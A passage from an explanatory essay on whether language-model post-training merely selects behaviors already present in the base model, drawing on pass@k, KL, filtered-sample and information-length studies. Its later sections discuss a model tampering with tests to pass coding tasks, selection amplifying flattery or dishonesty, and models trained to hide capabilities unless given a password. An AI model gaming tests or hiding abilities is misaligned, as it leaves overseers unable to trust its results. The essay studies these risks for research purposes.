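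Distillation, in which a smaller student model learns to imitate a larger teacher's output, can also remove rare behaviors before a developer tries to reward them. If the developer samples from the teacher in a way that favors common responses, the student may see few examples of rare ones. Yue and colleagues found that distillation from a stronger teacher can expand the range of problems a model solves, but a small student can also lose some of its teacher's abilities.

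Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, studied this loss in a simple two-dimensional distribution with eight clusters of points. A teacher covered six clusters, while a distilled student covered three or four. They then rewarded points near one cluster. Training the student on this reward usually gave lower rewards and less stable results than training the teacher on it and then distilling, and more training didn't solve the problem.

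Cha and Cho describe two obstacles to restoring a behavior that a student model lost in distillation. The student's samples rarely include the behavior, so there is little to reward. A KL penalty toward the student also penalizes restoring the behavior, and if its probability were zero, restoring it would require infinite KL divergence. But they acknowledge that a distilled language model will rarely give a lost behavior a probability of exactly zero. Because the penalty grows only logarithmically as the behavior becomes rarer, the lack of samples is probably the greater obstacle in many cases.

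Their experiment with SmolLM2 language models also favored training before distillation, but it is weaker evidence about rare behaviors. The target was a model that had learned from low-temperature samples, so the reward favored text that was already likely. The two reference models had 360 million and 135 million parameters, so model size could explain some of the difference.

### Lucky answers, attempt limits and prompts

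A correct answer doesn't always show that a model can solve a problem. Answers in the AIME contest are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems their models had solved. For the base model, they found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems, excluding one ambiguous case.

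These checks cover few problems, but they suggest that most of the base model's successes were not luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and argues that this reveals improvements that ordinary pass@k misses. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in the agent tasks that Oh and colleagues used, because the model must take actions that bring about the right result.

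The conclusion can also depend on the number of attempts. Behavior B would be missing from 128 base-model attempts 98.7% of the time, so it would usually look new if training made it common. With enough attempts, hardly any behavior would look new, because a language model normally gives every finite response some probability. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of tasks with any chance of success.

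*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines an agent's boundary as what it can solve with unlimited attempts and a separate limit on how many times it can interact with its environment. Under that definition, training can hardly ever expand the boundary if a solution fits within the interaction limit. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) nevertheless credits the first paper with showing that reinforcement learning can take agents beyond their boundary. Any such finding must rest on a finite number of attempts, and more attempts could reverse it.

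A gain in pass@k at large k does not rule out reweighting either. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives the optimal distribution for an objective that rewards pass@k with a KL penalty. This distribution still reweights the base distribution. It multiplies the probabilities of all successful responses to a problem by the same factor, which is larger for problems the model rarely solves.

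For B at β = 0.2, the ordinary objective gives a success rate of 1.5%. If training instead rewards at least one success in eight attempts, the calculated rate is about 21%. Pass@8 then rises from 0.08% in the base model to 84%, and pass@128 rises from 1.3% to nearly 100%. Every successful response was already possible under the base model, even though 128 attempts would probably have produced none of them.

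A base model's measured success also depends on the prompt. Yue and colleagues gave base models the same prompts as trained models, without worked examples, and the base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless responses. A better prompt might have produced more successes. Oh and colleagues used a harness to more than triple pass@32 on BFCL, and Wang and colleagues nearly doubled a base model's accuracy by supplying a two-token opening.

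Changing the prompt does not alter the network, so a prompt that elicits a behavior from the base model can show that post-training was unnecessary for that behavior. But a prompt with worked examples may also provide information the model lacked. Failure under an unhelpful prompt is even harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to do the task or may be continuing the wrong kind of text.

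## Which versions of "only selects" can be tested

People who disagree about whether training added a behavior often mean different things by "selects". Under one common meaning, no experimental result could show that post-training does more than select.

### A claim that no experiment could refute

A language model gives each possible next token a score and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and rescales the results to sum to one. Because e to any finite power is positive, every token gets some probability, and so does every finite response. A trained model's distribution is therefore always a reweighting of its base model's, with the weight

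w(y) = trained model's probability of y ÷ base model's probability of y

*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) states the same fact in terms of rewards. Any fine-tuned model maximizes a KL-penalized objective if the reward for each response is β times the logarithm of this ratio.

This is true of any two models with the same vocabulary. If a developer replaced every parameter with a random number, the result would still count as a selection from the base model, and the base model would count as a selection from the post-trained one. Pretraining also "only selects" in this sense, because it starts from a random network that gives every response some probability. People who credit a model's abilities to pretraining don't mean that the random network already had them. To be testable, the claim needs a limit that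 a real training run could exceed.

### Five claims that could turn out false

One testable version of the claim is that a trained model stays within a fixed KL divergence of its base model, such as 40 nats over a whole response. A researcher who can read both models' probabilities can check this by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging the log ratio of the trained model's probability to the base model's.

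The claim could instead be that whatever the trained model usually does on a prompt, the base model does at least once in some stated number of samples, say a million. Pass@k experiments test this for correct answers. If the behavior didn't appear in a million samples, its probability under the base model would very likely be below 3 in a million. The claim also has to fix the prompt and the sampling settings. Otherwise, its defenders can always respond to a failed test by proposing a better prompt or better settings.

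A developer could also try to reproduce the trained model by fine-tuning the base model only on its own filtered responses. This version of the claim fails if careful attempts fall clearly short of the trained model.

A fourth version limits how much information the selector (whatever judges the responses, such as a filter, a reward or a person) has to supply. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a developer samples k responses to a prompt and marks each one right or wrong, the marks carry at most k bits.

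Finally, "only selects" could mean that post-training only changes how strongly a model uses internal features it already had, such as the "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Finding a feature that the trained model needs for some behavior but that the base model lacks would refute this. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports that post-trained Llama models consistently contain more information about human preferences than their pretrained versions. This is some evidence that post-training adds features, though stronger use of existing ones might have the same effect.

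These claims can disagree about a single training run. Suppose training raises one particular response from a probability of 10^-30 to one half:

| Claim | What would refute it | Does the claim survive this case? |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence stays under 40 nats | A larger measured divergence | Yes, since the change takes about 34 nats (49 bits) |
| A million base-model samples include the behavior | A million samples without it | No |
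| Fine-tuning on filtered samples reproduces it | Careful attempts that fall short | No, since there is nothing to keep |
| The selector needs at most 1,000 bits | Proof that fewer bits can't be enough | Yes, since about 100 bits identify the response |
| Training reuses existing features | A necessary feature that the base model lacks | Unclear without looking inside |

Drawing a billion samples a second since the Big Bang would give about a 0.04% chance of seeing this response. The opposite disagreement is also possible. If training changes word choice by 0.05 nats per token in 2,000-token responses, the divergence is 100 nats, even if the base model shows every behavior of interest within a few samples.

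Internal tests and output tests can disagree too. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to recognize which capabilities a query requires. Using Llama 3.1 8B's activity, the probes got all three labels right for 94% of queries, while the model got them right for 68% when prompted with four worked examples. The probes were trained on labeled queries, so the gap doesn't come only from knowledge the model failed to express. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) trained models to hide capabilities unless given a password. Sampling without the password could easily miss such a capability, and training that brought it out would then seem to have created it.

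### Partial credit and accessible support

Whether training can find a rare response depends on what information the selector has. In the earlier 100-step task, the base model has even odds at each step, so it completes the whole task about once in 10^30 attempts. A developer who could check each step before moving on would need only about 200 single-step attempts. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the outcome is rewarded, any algorithm may, in the worst case, need exponentially many reward queries to improve significantly on the base model.

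Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, compared the two kinds of reward on a single AIME problem. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Training with a reward for the final answer raised this to 10.2%, while partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. They conclude that a detailed enough reward can teach behaviors with negligible support in the base model. But 3.9% is about 5 successes in 128 attempts, so under the sampling version, training with either reward selected something the model could already do, and the final-answer reward was much less effective. They also trained a copy of the model to avoid the correct answer, which reduced its success rate to zero. Training with partial credit then taught this copy more of the steps, but the copy still never reached the answer.

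Li and Liu's idea of accessible support, the behaviors a model can produce in practice, allows for search as well as sampling. Li and Liu distinguish four regimes:

| Regime | Before training | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The base model produces the behavior reliably, and the training data includes plenty of it | Makes the behavior more stable |
| Tail reweighting | The behavior is rare, but appears with enough samples | Makes it common |
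| Barrier-crossing discovery | Reaching the behavior takes a series of unlikely steps | Needs search, rewards for steps, tools or interaction |
| Unsupported | Neither samples nor demonstrations reach the behavior | Can't produce it without new information or a different learning process |

They count the first two as elicitation, but a behavior's regime depends on the budget. A laboratory that drew a hundred samples would probably say that a training run created B, the one-in-10,000 behavior, while one that drew 100,000 would say that the same run only reweighted the tail. Li and Liu accept this, and describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept, relative to a base model, a decoding method, an evaluation and a computing budget, with no single correct way to estimate it. The term is only useful in a dispute if both sides agree on the budget beforehand. One reasonable choice is the number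 of samples the training run drew.

Li and Liu also suggest that reweighting reaches a natural boundary as the base probability approaches zero, because the required weight grows without limit. But the developer would run out of samples long before the base probability reached zero.

### Counting the selector's information

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to measure how much information post-training has to add. They define superficial alignment by program length, so they looked for short programs that make a pretrained model perform well. The models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K's grade-school math problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised OLMo3-32B to 72.2%. The shortest successful programs mostly contained a compressed prompt, longer ones contained compressed training examples, and the longest contained new parameters.

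OLMo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best performance on GSM8K, whereas its post-trained version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits. On this view, post-training surfaces an ability by greatly shortening the instructions a user still has to provide. The post-training data also included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the difference.

Other researchers have tested how much training can achieve by changing only a few parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Morris and colleagues used reinforcement learning to change just 13 numbers (26 bytes) and reported that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76% to 91% on GSM8K. They also give 88.2%, a figure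 from other researchers, as the untrained model's score, so the gain may be much smaller. Selecting among whole networks can also take little information. When Gan and Isola chose 50 of 5,000 noisy copies of a model, the choice conveyed at most about 400 bits (50 bytes).

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of what a model learns from its training data. They record the model's loss on each example just before training on it, subtract the final model's average loss on new examples, and add up the differences. Random labels give a total of about zero, because nothing learned from them helps with new examples. *Bits That Count* applies this measure and finds that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level. In many cases, a few bits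 from a single example were enough for a model to reach much of its best performance.

A single example can have a large effect because it can settle which ability to use. Suppose a model has 1,024 equally likely ways to read a task, and only one gives the answer in the example. Seeing that answer provides 10 bits, enough to identify the right reading. A yes-or-no answer that half of the readings would give provides only one bit, so the model would need about ten such examples.

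These measurements can support the information version much more easily than they can refute it. Finding a short program proves that one is enough, but nobody can compute the shortest possible length in general, so failing to find one proves little. Vergara-Browne and colleagues therefore report only upper bounds. They also count the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it, so a response with a probability of 10^-30 takes only about 100 bits to specify, even though no feasible amount of sampling would have found it.

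### The filtered-sample test

Reproducing a behavior from filtered samples comes closest to what people usually mean by selection. Li and Liu recommend comparing reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on samples selected by a reward or checker, because ordinary demonstrations may lack the rare successes that can be found using a reward.

To test whether selection can produce B, a developer would first fix the prompts, the filter and the number of samples. The filter should apply the same standard as the original training and only keep or discard responses. If it edited them, or if another model wrote them, the test would no longer isolate selection. Sampling should use the base model's own probabilities, because a lower temperature would add sharpening. Ten million samples would provide about 1,000 examples of B. The developer would then compare the original post-trained model with four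 controls on new prompts:

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Base model | How common B is without training |
| Best-of-n from the base model, using the filter | What the filter can find while the network stays the same |
| Base model fine-tuned on 1,000 unfiltered samples | The effect of training on its own output |
| Base model fine-tuned on 1,000 filtered samples | The added effect of the filter |

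If the filtered model matches the original and the unfiltered model stays close to the base model, the filter explains the change. If the unfiltered model also matches the original, the filter was unnecessary. If best-of-n finds B but the filtered model rarely shows it, the base model could produce B, but the fine-tuning failed to make it common.

The unfiltered control matters because its results vary widely. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), a post-trained Qwen3-4B got worse on two coding tests after training on its own unfiltered responses, but improved after training on responses it had verified itself. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports a gain of 5.2 points without a filter and 10.2 points with two filters, so the filters account for only about half of the larger gain. However, that method goes beyond plain training on the model's own output, because it also trained the model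 toward a copy of itself that had seen an answer and a rationale.

The apparent effect of a filter also depends on how success is measured. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), filtering for correctness improved success on a single attempt in three coding benchmarks but hardly changed success over many attempts. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compares filters on the same stream of problems with the same number of kept examples, and includes a frozen model as a further control. No self-trained model in this comparison got more than 1 of 128 samples right on any problem that the starting model had never solved.

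Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, ran most of the test, but without the unfiltered control. The answer to each problem was a count, sum or similar result after several operations on a range of integers. Chaudhry drew 192 samples from Qwen3-4B-Base for each of 100 problems, then fine-tuned the base model on the correct ones to produce a filtered model. GRPO used the same problems, checker and total number of samples (19,200), but drew the samples from the latest model throughout training. With greedy decoding, the base model solved 67.3% of the test problems, the filtered model 69.6% and the GRPO model 78.8%. Chaudhry tried nine settings for the filtered model and one for GRPO, so poor tuning of the filtered model probably doesn't explain the gap.

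The base model solved 98 of 100 test problems at least once in 64 attempts. This supports the sampling version, because the attempts included correct solutions to select from. But imitating the successful attempts once wasn't enough, which goes against the version that relies on one round of filtered fine-tuning.

GRPO may have done better than filtering for several reasons. It learns from wrong answers as well as right ones, and it drew new samples 300 times from an improving model. The filtered data also came mostly from easy problems, with only 595 of the 7,961 kept responses from the hardest third. When Chaudhry ran three rounds of filtering on a subset of 73 problems, this closed about 30% of the gap between one round and GRPO. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on successful samples could match or beat PPO and an iterated form of DPO. As Chaudhry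 notes, that work kept sampling from the current model, so fresh samples may matter more than learning from failures.

Greedy decoding also hid some of the change. With ordinary sampling, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 51–54% in the filtered models and 70–77% in the GRPO models. But a control that rewarded only answer format reached 60%, so the filtered models' gain could have come entirely from formatting. The experiment covers one kind of task and one base model.

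If a model passes the filtered-sample test, selection is enough to produce the behavior from that base model, with that filter and that many samples. The original training may still have worked differently. One developer might make refusals common by filtering the base model's responses, and another by paying people to write them. Filtered samples could reproduce the refusal rate of both models, but only the first developer used selection. The two models might also differ in behaviors that nobody measured. To find out which method was used, a researcher would need the training records, including which responses were rewarded and where they came from.

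Failing the test also doesn't show that the original training created an ability, because Chaudhry's filtered models fell short on problems that the base model could nearly always solve within 64 attempts.

### From a mostly benign base model to a benign result

Even if post-training only selects from what the base model would write, the trained model may not inherit the base model's good character. The argument that it does is that nearly everything the base model writes is harmless, so whatever training picks from it must be nearly harmless too. The Bayesian view of training, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also discusses, makes this argument more tempting because it treats the base model as the prior.

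The argument fails because what is true of most responses may not be true of the selected ones. Suppose a share m of the base model's responses is harmful, and a strict filter keeps a share s of all responses. Then, among the responses it keeps,

harmful share ≤ m ÷ s

If m, the share of the base model's responses that are harmful, is 0.1% and the filter keeps half of all responses, at most 0.2% of those kept are harmful. If the filter keeps only 1 in 10,000, the bound is 1,000%, so every kept response could be harmful. The quantilizer's guarantee uses the same inequality, so it also weakens as selection gets stricter.

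On a very hard programming task, a base model might pass the tests honestly in only 1 response out of 20,000 and pass by tampering with them in another 1 out of 20,000. Tampering would then occur in 0.005% of all responses but in half of those that pass, so its low overall rate is little reassurance about a response selected for passing.

A developer can check the selected responses directly. If 300 randomly chosen responses that passed the filter include no harmful ones, probably fewer than 1% of all responses that pass it are harmful. Reading 300 ordinary responses from the base model would reveal almost nothing about that percentage.

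Selected responses should keep the base model's traits that are unrelated to what the filter rewards. If a filter checks only whether a proof is correct, the correct proofs should be about as polite and honest as before. This is a good reason not to expect a trained model to be alien in every respect. But if 5% of responses have a harmful trait and those responses are four times as likely to pass, the trait rises to 17% after one round and 98% after five. Emergent misalignment also shows that a trait can spread to prompts the filter never covered. And human-like traits include dishonesty and cruelty, which are fairly common in pretraining text.

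A second reply is that very rare behaviors need strong and consistent selection, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Clay and colleagues found some evidence for this when they rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that initially produced it in 3.5% of responses learned to do so nearly every time, but one that started at 0.3% reached only 0.7%. Rarity was less of an obstacle when a model also got partial credit for coming close. A third model, which started at 0.5%, reached 10% without partial credit and nearly 50% with it.

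Consistent selection can also make up for weak selection, as in iterated filtering. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) proves in a simplified model that the number of training rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds against the desired behavior. If B were equally likely on every prompt, a training run of Chaudhry's size would have an 85% chance of sampling it at least once.

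The second reply is therefore fairly convincing for harmful behaviors unrelated to the reward. It is much weaker for test tampering, flattery or anything else that reliably earns a high score, because the reward selects for the behavior at every step.

### Credit for the candidates and for the selector

Selection needs both a source of candidates and a selector, and measured in bits, the selector's share is very small. Suppose a typical B response has a base probability of 10^-200. Identifying it with a code based on the model's probabilities takes about 664 bits. Narrowing the choice to B takes only 13.3 of them. The rest specify which B response appears, which depends on the base model's distribution and on chance. But those 13.3 bits account for the whole difference between an assistant that always shows B and the base model, which hardly ever does.

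Changing one part while keeping the other fixed is more informative. If two developers apply opposite filters to the same base model, the filters explain why their assistants differ. If they apply the same training to two base models and only one improves much, as happened with Qwen and Llama on Countdown, the difference comes from the base models. These comparisons don't add up to a general split, such as 80% for pretraining and 20% for post-training, just as no one can say how much of a field's area is due to its length.

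Mitchell and colleagues found a way to make such a swap without training new models. They divided the token probabilities of a small fine-tuned model by those of its base model, then used the ratios to reweight a large base model's probabilities. With Llama 2, for example, they could combine pretraining at 70 billion parameters with fine-tuning at 7 billion. In evaluations by GPT-4, using a larger model for pretraining mainly made answers more factual, while using a larger model for fine-tuning mainly made them more helpful. This supports the common view that knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, though the experiments compared the effects of model size at each stage, not the stages themselves.

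The selector may also depend heavily on pretraining. Developers often build reward models from pretrained language models, and in self-training the model judges its own responses. With repeated rounds, each new set of candidates also reflects earlier selection, so the contributions of pretraining and selection become harder to separate.

When something goes wrong, it may be more useful to ask which change would have prevented it. In the tampering example, the developer could try to remove every description of test tampering from the pretraining text, but the model might still work out how to tamper from its general knowledge of programming. Protecting the tests from changes would remove the reward for tampering and would probably be much easier.
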